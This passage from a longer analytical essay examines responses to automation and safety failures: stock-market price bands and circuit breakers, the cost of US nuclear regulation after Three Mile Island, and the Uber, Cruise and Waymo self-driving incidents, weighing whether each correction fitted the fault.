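
Stock exchanges have had to decide when to interrupt automated trading. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was about 9% below its previous close.

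Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. A fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500 index of large companies. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster.

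As prices fell, many automated traders stopped trading individual shares. For some orders, the only offers left were placeholders that nobody had expected to use, and a few shares traded at a penny or at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Futures prices had begun to recover after an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in them for five seconds. This suggests that even a very short halt can help, though it is a single case.

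Economists have disputed how much the one large order mattered, and US prosecutors later charged a trader in London with manipulating the same futures market. The regulators could act without settling the dispute because they could prevent trades at absurd prices whatever had started the fall, much as the Therac-25's new hardware could cut off an overdose whichever software error had caused it.

In June 2010, exchanges began to pause trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. But a single mistaken trade could trigger a pause. From April 2013, the exchanges replaced this rule with price bands, which block such a trade before it happens. For large companies, the limits are usually 5% above and below the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If the best offer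 falls to $95 and stays there for 15 seconds, trading halts for five minutes. The bands were twice as wide just after the market opened and just before it closed.

### When the halts fired 1,278 times

On 24 August 2015, US markets opened sharply lower after steep falls in Chinese shares. SEC staff reported in *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* that the price bands triggered 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds. Many of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share.

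A fund of this kind normally stays close to the value of its holdings because dealers profit from any gap. If the fund is too cheap, they buy it and sell the shares it holds. They can do this only if they know what those shares are worth and can trade them. If shares making up a fifth of a fund have stopped trading, and their true value may have moved by 10% in either direction, the fund's value is uncertain by 2%. A dealer who usually earns a few hundredths of a percent on a trade will then demand a much better price or stop dealing.

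With fewer dealers, ordinary sell orders pushed some funds far below the value of their holdings. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly traded 26% below its previous close, on a day when the index never fell much more than 5%. The bands could then slow the recovery, because a fund that has fallen 26% must rise 35% to regain its previous price, and a 10% band allows that only in stages, with a possible halt at each one.

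The halts were only part of the cause, because many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late that morning, which also left dealers without prices. But a safeguard that engineers had designed for one share at a time clearly interfered with funds that depended on hundreds. Perrow warned about this kind of interaction, and it would have been hard to find by testing the bands on single shares.

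The exchanges kept the bands but changed how they worked. In 2016, they revised the price used to calculate the day's first bands when a share opens without a trade. In 2017, they changed the rules so that a halted share would reopen through an auction on its home exchange, with limits that widen gradually if buyers and sellers can't agree. In 2019, the SEC made the bands permanent and ended the doubling of their width at the opening. Until then, the bands had been a pilot scheme that would lapse unless regulators renewed it, so regulators had to reconsider them regularly.

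### China's four-day circuit breaker

A market-wide circuit breaker stops all trading when an index falls too far. China introduced one on 4 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market for the day.

The index hit both limits on the first day. When trading resumed after the 15-minute halt, its loss reached 7% in only about seven minutes. The index hit both limits again on 7 January, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening, after four trading days.

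*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) gives a theory of how a circuit breaker can cause the fall it is supposed to stop. In its model, the more optimistic of two groups of investors borrows money to buy more shares. This is fairly safe while they can sell at any moment, but if the market closes they are stuck with their debts and can't respond to bad news. As a closure becomes more likely, they sell shares to reduce their borrowing. The buyers are the pessimists, who will pay less, so the price drops towards the level that triggers a closure, making one more likely still. Economists call this the magnet effect.

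Suppose one of the optimists has $100 of savings and borrows another $100 to buy shares. She can sell some on the way down if the price falls steadily, but if the market closes and reopens with the shares 50% lower, she loses all her savings. Even a small chance of that gives her a reason to hurry and sell before trading stops.

The model is a plausible explanation of those two days in January, but it doesn't establish that the breaker was the main cause. It leaves out panic and mistaken orders, which a halt might give people time to correct, so a breaker can hardly help in the model. Bad news about China's economy and currency also came out that week. After the breaker was removed, the main Shanghai index still fell 5.3% on 11 January and 6.4% on 26 January.

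China's particular design probably made things worse. Its two limits were only two points apart, at 5% and 7%, and reaching the second ended trading for the day. The first two limits of the US market-wide breaker are at 7% and 13%, and reaching the second stops trading for only 15 minutes. The US breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, each time at the first limit. On two of those days, the S&P 500 closed more than 9% down. With China's two-point gap, the second US limit would have been 9%, and the market would have closed early on both days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the US halts had calmed trading.

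### Why the markets corrected sooner

China dropped its circuit breaker after four days, and US exchanges began adjusting their price bands within about a year of August 2015, but Metro took more than fifteen years to bring back automatic driving. Part of the difference is justified. An exchange can change a rule overnight, reverse it a week later, and cancel some of the trades that went wrong. Metro had to replace track equipment, retrain its drivers and convince a safety regulator, and a mistake could have killed people.

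The constraints also produced very different amounts of evidence. Every halt on an exchange is public, and the people it costs money complain at once. Manual driving added a minute or two to each passenger's trip, and few passengers would have blamed the delay on a decision from 2009. While trains were driven manually, Metro also built up no record of automatic operation that might have reassured anyone, which is an example of the hot stove effect. Metro could have gathered some of that evidence by running automatic trains without passengers, as it did before the 2024 return, with more than 3,500 test stops.

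A fast correction is not always a good one, either. China's regulator removed its circuit breaker instead of widening the gap between the limits, so it never found out whether a better version would have worked.

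## Cost studies of nuclear power after Three Mile Island

People who think societies overreact to accidents often cite American nuclear power. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, with no detectable effect on anyone's health. Many reactors then under construction in the United States took far longer and cost far more than earlier ones, and no utility began building another for about thirty years. Whether this was overcorrection depends partly on how much of the extra cost came from the response to the accident, and researchers disagree about that.

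### A failure between automation and operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, describes the sequence of events in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. But the valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped as steam.

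The operators thought the valve had closed because a lamp on the control panel went out. Engineers had added the lamp after the valve stuck open during start-up tests, but it showed only whether the mechanism that opened the valve had power, not whether the valve was actually open.

Emergency pumps had started automatically and were forcing water into the reactor. No instrument showed whether water covered the core, so the operators relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a connected tank. The level was high, and they feared that the tank would fill completely, so they cut back the emergency water. They also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate, and the core overheated.

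At Three Mile Island, the automatic systems mostly worked, and operators acting on false information overrode one of them. Giving operators more manual control, as Washington's Metro did in 2009, would have constrained the wrong part of the system.

The industry had also missed a warning. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency water. They found the open valve in time, with the reactor at low power, but the lesson never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

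### Matching the changes to the fault

The NRC's 1980 action plan required many changes at existing plants, and the most important ones correspond closely to what went wrong.

| What went wrong | What changed |
|---|---|
| The lamp showed the command to the valve | Instruments that sense the valve's actual position, and tests of relief valves |
| Nothing showed whether water covered the core | Instruments that warn of inadequate core cooling |
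| Operators misread the pressurizer level and cut back the emergency water | More simulator training, and procedures based on symptoms, which operators can follow before they know the cause |
| Alarms and indicators confused the crew | Reviews of control-room design and a display of the most important safety readings |
| Nobody on the shift recognised the leak | An adviser with engineering training on each shift |
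| The Davis-Besse warning did not spread | Programmes for collecting and sharing operating experience |

Other changes had less to do with how the accident happened. The NRC's list of changes that followed it includes fire protection and programmes to detect alcohol and drug abuse among workers. Neither fire nor alcohol caused the meltdown, and the fire rules were more a response to a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. These rules may have been good, but they make it difficult to estimate the cost of the response to Three Mile Island, because the regulator was responding to several problems at once.

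### Construction costs before and after 1979

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) is the largest historical comparison. It covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built in the world. It uses overnight cost, which is what a reactor would cost if it were built overnight and so accrued no interest.

Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, published by AEI, cites findings that US reactors under construction at the time of the accident and finished later had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. A chart in the same report shows costs for this group reaching nearly $11,000 per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars, and construction times of roughly 13 to 17 years. These plants made up about a third of the US fleet, according to the Breakthrough Institute's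 *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*.

The factor of 2.8 can't all be due to the accident. If costs were already rising 10% a year, and the later group began construction seven years after the earlier one on average, the trend alone would have made the later group 1.95 times as expensive. That leaves a factor of about 1.4 for everything that happened after 1979. Even without the accident, the later group would have contained more troubled projects, because slow projects spend more years under construction and so make up a disproportionate share of those being built on any given date.

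The new rules did not ruin every project they affected. The Breakthrough Institute, where two of the researchers worked, summarized the research in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, which cites St. Lucie 2 in Florida as an example. Its builders began before the accident and finished in six years, at a cost of $3,100 per kilowatt.

Costs rose much more slowly in most of the other countries, and in South Korea they fell. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Something about the United States therefore probably raised costs there, but regulation was only one of the differences. South Korea had a single utility that designed, built and ran all its reactors, and it had skipped the early experimental models.

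Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected to both the data and the conclusion. They wrote that the French figures left out €10 billion of engineering and other costs, and that the South Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility without an independent audit. They thought the early US demonstration reactors were too small and too different from modern reactors to reveal much about them. With those early reactors excluded, costs rose from the 1970s onwards in almost every country.

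Koomey and colleagues also objected to leaving out interest. At 8% a year, with even spending, interest adds about 27% to the cost of a reactor that takes six years to build and about 80% to the cost of one that takes fourteen. If new rules after the accident caused the delays, overnight costs, which exclude interest, understate how much those rules added to the cost of reactors. Koomey and colleagues accepted that the accident raised costs through stricter requirements and longer construction, but they cautioned against blaming it for the industry's decline, since 40% of US reactor cancellations had come before it.

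Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that their critics had confused several different measures, such as the trend in reactor costs and the gap between a project's estimated and final costs. The distinction is fair, since a country can build expensive reactors on budget. But it does not answer the objection about trends that began before 1979, and Koomey and colleagues have the better case on that point.

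### Safety rules, labour and management

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks construction costs into parts, because totals alone can't separate the effects of new safety rules from those of badly run building sites. It uses a government database to follow 61 categories of cost for one standard reactor design from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase.

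That 72% reflects several causes, though it is sometimes taken as the cost of regulation. In 1988, the database's compilers blamed the spread of safety rules, owners' and designers' reactions to them, rework as designs kept changing, and low morale. A designer who adds paperwork out of fear of an inspector is responding to regulation, even if no rule requires it.

Productivity fell sharply between 1979 and 1980. Over the whole period, the amount of steel and concrete that nuclear workers installed per hour declined five to six times as fast as in the construction industry generally. In interviews, workers said they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of poor management and workflow. They lacked tools and materials, worked in overcrowded areas or had to wait for other crews. New rules can cause some of this lost time by forcing crews to redo work, but they don't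 explain the lack of tools.

Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated how much safety rules added to costs only for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attributed roughly 30% of the rise in its direct costs between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and procedures interfering with construction. Those direct costs were 3% to 4% of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987. The researchers also had to use judgement to divide the same lost productivity among regulation, design changes and worsening work practices.

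*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compared two estimates for a large reactor entering service in 1987. The estimate reflecting the better US projects was $1.46 billion and 72 months, while the one reflecting the median project was $2.53 billion and 98 months. Both sets of builders worked under the same regulator in the same era, so a company could avoid much of the extra cost by running the project well.

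In the model, the regulator caused 22.2% of the difference in cost, including interest, and 13% of the delay. The design and management team caused 40.6% of the extra cost. These results depend heavily on the assumptions, some of which come from a different era. For example, the figure for lost productivity comes from a project in Georgia around 2020. The baseline is also a plant that already complied with the rules of the 1980s, so the regulator's share excludes anything those rules added to the cost of every plant.

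| Comparison | Result | Share assigned to regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Lovering and colleagues: US reactors before and after the accident | Median overnight cost 2.8 times as high | None calculated |
| Eash-Gates and colleagues: one reactor design, 1976–1987 | 72% of the increase was in indirect costs | None calculated |
| Eash-Gates and colleagues: direct costs of the containment building, 1976–2017 | Costs more than doubled | Roughly 30% |
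| Forsyth and colleagues: median and better projects, 1987 | $1.31 billion more, including interest | 22.2% |

No one has isolated the share of US nuclear costs that the response to Three Mile Island caused. The two percentages in the last column measure narrower things and should not be averaged. The evidence does support the more limited criticism that regulators imposed many requirements on plants that were already half built. A change that costs little on a drawing, such as moving a pipe, can delay everyone on the site once the concrete has set.

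### Gains in safety and reliability

The NRC says the changes significantly improved safety, though its summary gives no figure. No other US commercial reactor has melted down since, in more than 4,000 reactor-years of operation. If meltdowns occurred at a rate of one per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of going that long without one would be less than 2%. This record is good evidence that the plants are now fairly safe, but much weaker evidence that the new rules made them so, because nobody knows how often reactors would have melted down without them.

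Reliability improved too. US reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. Better training and shared operating experience probably helped, but so did shorter refuelling stops and changes of ownership.

The case for the changes that address how the accident happened is strong even without these statistics. A position sensor on a valve is cheap compared with a reactor, and the owners of Three Mile Island lost a reactor because they lacked one. It is much less clear that the rules from those years, taken together, were worth their cost.

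### The backfit rule

The NRC itself came to see a need to limit backfits, its term for new requirements on existing plants. In 1985 it adopted a rule that set a stricter test for imposing them. A court struck down the rule in 1987 because it left unclear whether the NRC could limit basic protection on the basis of cost, and the NRC issued a corrected version the next year.

The current eCFR text of *§ 50.109 Backfitting* requires the NRC to show that a backfit would substantially increase overall protection and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. The analysis can cover the cost of downtime or construction delay, workers' radiation exposure, and whether the change would make the plant more complex in a way that affects safety. It can also consider whether the backfit is interim or final and, if interim, why the NRC should impose it before the final version is ready.

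Suppose a $20 million modification would halve a reactor's yearly chance of a severe accident, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, for 30 years. It would reduce the total chance of an accident over that period by about 0.15 percentage points, so it would be worth its cost if an accident caused more than about $13 billion of damage. Two analysts could reach opposite decisions because they disagreed about the likely damage, but each would have to state an estimate.

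The test has exceptions. The NRC doesn't have to weigh costs when a plant needs a change to comply with existing requirements or to provide "adequate protection" of the public, and it may redefine what counts as adequate. If several methods would provide adequate protection, the owner can ordinarily choose the cheapest. The exceptions are reasonable, since a regulator should not have to license a dangerous plant because repairs are expensive. But a regulator that used them freely could avoid the test.

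The cost test doesn't apply to backfits that the NRC imposed before 21 October 1985, so it came too late for much of the construction that Lovering and colleagues studied. It also applies only when the NRC wants to add a requirement, and doesn't require the agency to check whether existing ones are still worthwhile.

### Analogue controls and shared software faults

Reactors have several redundant channels that can each trigger a safety system. Suppose there are four, any one of which is enough, and each fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all four will fail together one time in a trillion. But if 1% of failures come from a software error that all four share, they will fail together one time in 100,000, or ten million times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Adding a fifth copy of the same software would not reduce this risk, but adding a different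 kind of backup that fails one time in 100 would reduce it a hundredfold.

A 1993 policy on digital controls required applicants to analyse each possible common-cause failure. If one could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse backup, meaning one that the same fault was unlikely to affect. The control room also had to have independent displays and manual controls for the most critical functions. Dorman (2022) explains in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* that digital controls are generally more reliable than analogue ones but more exposed to common-cause failures, because analogue controls have no software. Engineers had worried about such failures since the mid-1960s, so the policy was a precaution and not a reaction to Three Mile Island.

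RTO Insider's *NRC Approves 1st Digital Conversion of Nuclear Plant Safety Controls* (2026) still described the US fleet as largely analogue. The policy probably contributed, because a second system and a long licence review make an upgrade more expensive. But the existing equipment also worked, and owners had little wish to shut a profitable plant to replace it. Dorman, then the NRC's senior staff official, wrote that the policy had worked. The American Nuclear Society reported that an expert committee had also found the NRC's position correct, though the committee urged the agency to keep revisiting its guidance on assessing such failures.

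The policy addressed a real failure mechanism, but it required a backup whenever a common-cause failure could disable a safety function, even if that possibility added very little risk. If the requirement kept a plant on ageing analogue parts, it could preserve a larger risk to avoid a smaller one. It is unknown how often this happened.

In May 2023, the NRC's commissioners approved a looser version, with edits, according to the NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Control*. An applicant can now use a risk assessment to argue that a diverse automatic backup is unnecessary. The staff did not think anyone could yet reliably estimate how often software fails in this way, so they proposed using deliberately pessimistic values and estimating how much the failure would add to the risk of core damage. The nuclear industry's trade association also wanted to apply risk assessments to the requirement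 for independent displays and manual controls. The staff refused because operators would need them if the digital system failed, which is a reasonable requirement given what happened with the lamp at Three Mile Island.

Digital upgrades are now going ahead. In August 2021, the NRC approved a relatively narrow one at the Waterford 3 reactor in Louisiana. In January 2026, it allowed Constellation, the owner of the two Limerick reactors in Pennsylvania, to replace their analogue safety controls with a digital system (NRC, 2026). Constellation (2026) put the cost of the project at $167 million. The company had applied in 2022, before the policy changed, so the old rules made such a conversion slow and expensive but not impossible.

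### Reactor shutdowns after Fukushima

In 2011, a tsunami flooded Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut the power to its cooling systems. Although the accident was not an automation failure, the shutdowns that followed elsewhere are useful natural experiments for studying the risks that a constraint adds.

Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha (2022) used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened without the closures. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They concluded that only someone who greatly overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident would consider the closures worthwhile.

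Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019) examined a different cause of harm in Japan, higher electricity prices. Prices rose when imported fossil fuel replaced nuclear power, so people used less heating in very cold weather. They estimated that this caused at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in the 21 cities they studied.

Both results depend on estimates of what would have happened without the shutdowns. Pausing to check other Japanese plants for the same weakness was reasonable, since an earthquake could have struck any of them, but the case for keeping safe reactors closed weakened with each winter. When US utilities cancelled reactors after 1979, similar deaths may have followed, but only where the Three Mile Island accident caused the cancellation and a coal plant replaced the reactor.

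### The case against loosening nuclear rules

Some critics think the claim that nuclear power is over-regulated now serves companies that want electricity quickly. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, argues that AI companies' demand for power has put unprecedented pressure on nuclear regulators. Some of those companies also invest in the firms that would supply their reactors, which the report considers a possible conflict of interest. A large reactor often takes ten to twenty years to develop, and Guerra and Khlaaf fear that governments will try to shorten that time by accepting more risk.

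Guerra and Khlaaf object particularly to a May 2025 executive order on reforming the NRC, which called for reconsidering two long-standing principles. The first, the linear no-threshold model, assumes that any dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportionate risk of cancer. The second is that plants should keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable. Guerra and Khlaaf say that neither has a well-tested replacement.

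The linear model can predict little harm from small doses. About 2 million people around Three Mile Island received an average of 1 millirem each, roughly a hundredth of the area's annual natural background dose. At the usual estimate of about one fatal cancer for every 2,000 rem spread across a population, the model predicts about one eventual death. A regulator can accept the model and still conclude that a particular rule costs too much for the exposure it prevents.

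Guerra and Khlaaf are right that high construction costs are a poor argument for abandoning radiation standards. The cost studies mostly attribute these costs to changing designs, rework and badly managed sites, and raising the permitted dose would do little to fix these problems. But Guerra and Khlaaf's argument doesn't justify changing requirements when a plant is half built. Regulators could keep the radiation standards and still settle more of the design before construction begins.

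That would require enough experienced staff to review designs early. In an interview for the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *How the Trump Administration Is Reshaping Nuclear Oversight*, former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane discussed what is at stake as the agency approves reactors faster with fewer people. If a hurried review misses a fault, the NRC may have to order the repair after the concrete has set.

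## Incident reports from self-driving cars

Engineers who make a self-driving car less likely to brake for nonexistent hazards may also make it slower to react to real ones. If they make it stop whenever a situation is unclear, it may block the road. The fix for one failure can therefore cause the next. Incidents involving Uber, Cruise and Waymo all seem to fit this pattern, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

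### Uber's one-second delay

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence of events to the tenth of a second.

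The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Even then the software did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a delay called "action suppression" because it worried that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very sudden increase in braking, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the danger remained after the delay and the permitted braking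 could no longer prevent a crash, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

When the software predicted the collision, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 miles an hour. It hit her at about 39. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had immediately braked as hard as Uber's limits allowed, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 miles an hour, because the limits made braking build up slowly. The same calculation gives an impact speed of a little over 20 with the faster build-up that Uber permitted after the crash. Brian Tefft estimated in 2011 that an average pedestrian's risk of death is about 10% at 23 miles an hour and 50% at 42.

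Removing only the delay would have helped little. Even with 1.2 seconds left, the permitted braking could not have prevented the crash, so the software would only have sounded its alert and started slowing the car gently a second earlier. The delay, the slow build-up of braking and the rule against braking hard for a crash the car could not avoid together removed most of the woman's protection.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, this braking prevented the crash in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The companies disabled it because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's, not to reduce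 false alarms.

Uber relied on the operator to make up for all of this. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely checked the video from inside the cars.

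The delay Uber added to reduce false alarms therefore removed protection, but the evidence does not show that it was the main cause of the death. Some delay may have been sensible in an experimental system, since frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore real ones. But Uber could have alerted the operator as soon as the delay began, or had the car brake gently while it checked whether the hazard was real.

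### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission a week later. The company resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, after making these changes:

| Problem in Tempe | Change before testing resumed |
|---|---|
| One-second delay before emergency braking | Removed in stages, with tests at each stage |
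| No hard braking if a crash was unavoidable | Hard braking even if it only softens the crash, with a faster build-up |
| Volvo's emergency braking switched off | Left on, with different radar frequencies and rules for which system has priority |
| Earlier positions discarded when the classification changed | Earlier positions kept |
| No expectation of people crossing mid-block | Crossing mid-block treated as a possible goal |
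| One distracted operator | Two operators, and a camera that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds |

Uber also set up a separate safety department, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and let any employee ask to halt testing. In the company's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman.

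Nearly every change corresponds to something that went wrong, so the response was proportionate. It is less certain that Uber solved the false-alarm problem. The company reported no increase in false hard braking after it removed the delay, but it had also cut its maximum testing speed from 45 miles an hour to 25. At the lower speed, a car needs less than a third of the distance to stop, so the software has much more time to check what it has detected.

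### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. A fraction of a second later it set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

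In January 2024, Cruise (2024) released an investigation that it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Exponent, the software based its response partly on which part of the car was hit. It should have recognised a frontal collision and made an emergency stop. But the woman was so close to the front of the car that the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software recorded a side collision and tried to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but it moved because Cruise's map had the edge of the lane wrong.

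A car that pulls over after a crash is trying to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the chance of another crash. Pulling over is often sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a crash, but it is very dangerous when someone is under the car. In this case, the car finally stopped because the woman's body made a wheel slip and the software detected a problem with the car's movement.

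Cruise had reasons to want its cars out of the way of traffic. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, writes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that companies had designed self-driving cars to stop when they couldn't resolve an uncertainty, and that the stopped cars then blocked streets and emergency vehicles in San Francisco, sometimes for hours. One driver got stuck among 20 Cruise cars that had lost contact with their operations centre.

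In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) raises the possibility that these complaints led Cruise to program the manoeuvre that dragged the woman, but he says only that "one can imagine" design decisions of this kind. Exponent reviewed Cruise's documents on the purpose of the manoeuvre, which was to move the car away from active traffic, but the public version of its report blacks out the justification for the rules on where a car could pull over.

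The dates also don't show whether complaints led Cruise to make its cars pull over. Cruise's safety report of November 2022 already described cars pulling over after some malfunctions, months before the angriest public hearings in the summer of 2023, but Cruise cars had blocked a San Francisco street in June 2022. Cruise could have adopted the manoeuvre without any complaints, because human drivers often move out of traffic after a minor collision. The causal link is a reasonable guess that dated design documents could confirm or refute.

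The manoeuvre was too hasty, whatever its origin. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, while the car was still dragging the woman. One of them later described seeing a pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. If the car had waited ten seconds, someone could probably have told it to stay where it was.

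### The recall and the suspension

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars on 2 November 2023. The company reported that with the new version, the car would have remained stationary after hitting the woman. The recall was meant to fix how the cars responded to a collision, but that fix would not by itself make the software better at anticipating such a crash. Koopman also criticised the car for speeding up towards the woman while she was crossing its lane, before the other driver hit her.

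The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, on the grounds that the car's response to the collision was unsafe and that Cruise had failed to disclose the pull-over at a meeting the day after the crash. According to Cruise, its staff tried to play the full video at that meeting over a poor internet connection and waited for questions, but none came. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but nobody mentioned it there. Cruise also left it out of its first two written reports to NHTSA.

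The report by Cruise's law firm calls the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" but finds no proof that employees intended to mislead the regulators. That finding deserves some caution because the firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. The report also notes that two senior employees were reportedly relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

The suspension partly punished Cruise for withholding information. This couldn't repair the software, but the silence was also a failure, because a regulator that learns about a dangerous manoeuvre from another agency, as the DMV did, can't decide promptly whether the other cars should stay on the road. Cruise continued driverless service for three weeks after the crash. The suspension still allowed testing with a human driver. To get its permits back, Cruise had to explain the cause, show that it had tested a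 remedy and account for the missing information.

### The end of Cruise's robotaxis

Cruise paused driverless service in every city within days of the suspension. Its chief executive resigned, and in December 2023 it cut 24% of its workforce. A year later, GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis and move the work into driver-assistance features for ordinary cars. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, and cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business.

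The crash probably contributed a lot to that decision. Cruise lost more than a year of driverless service while its main rival, Waymo, expanded. But the business had lost about $1.9 billion in 2022, before the crash, and no regulator had banned it permanently. The direct penalties were small by comparison. Fortune (2024) reported a possible fine of $1.5 million over the omissions, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites a news report of a settlement with the pedestrian for more than $8 million.

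Nobody outside GM can say whether the company would have continued the programme without the crash. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the Quinn Emanuel report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. It would therefore be a mistake, or at least premature, to attribute the end of the programme to overregulation.

### Waymo's remote checks

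On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark, and Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended service.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and they worked in smaller power cuts. In a larger one, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up.

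A small increase in requests can cause long delays. If ten remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, together they can answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 25, the queue grows by five cars every minute, and after 20 minutes 100 cars are waiting and a new request takes about five minutes to reach the front. The stopped cars also get in each other's way. According to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to sort out if remote staff deal with each car separately.

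This is the clearest of the three cases of a safeguard causing a failure, because Waymo attributes some of the delays to the checks. But Waymo describes the checks as an early precaution and does not connect them to any accident, so they are not overcorrection after a failure. They are closer to an interim constraint that nobody reviewed as the fleet grew. Waymo is now refining them and giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that the cars can cross dark intersections more decisively. It has not published how many cars stalled or how long they waited, so it is hard to judge how much of the gridlock the checks caused.

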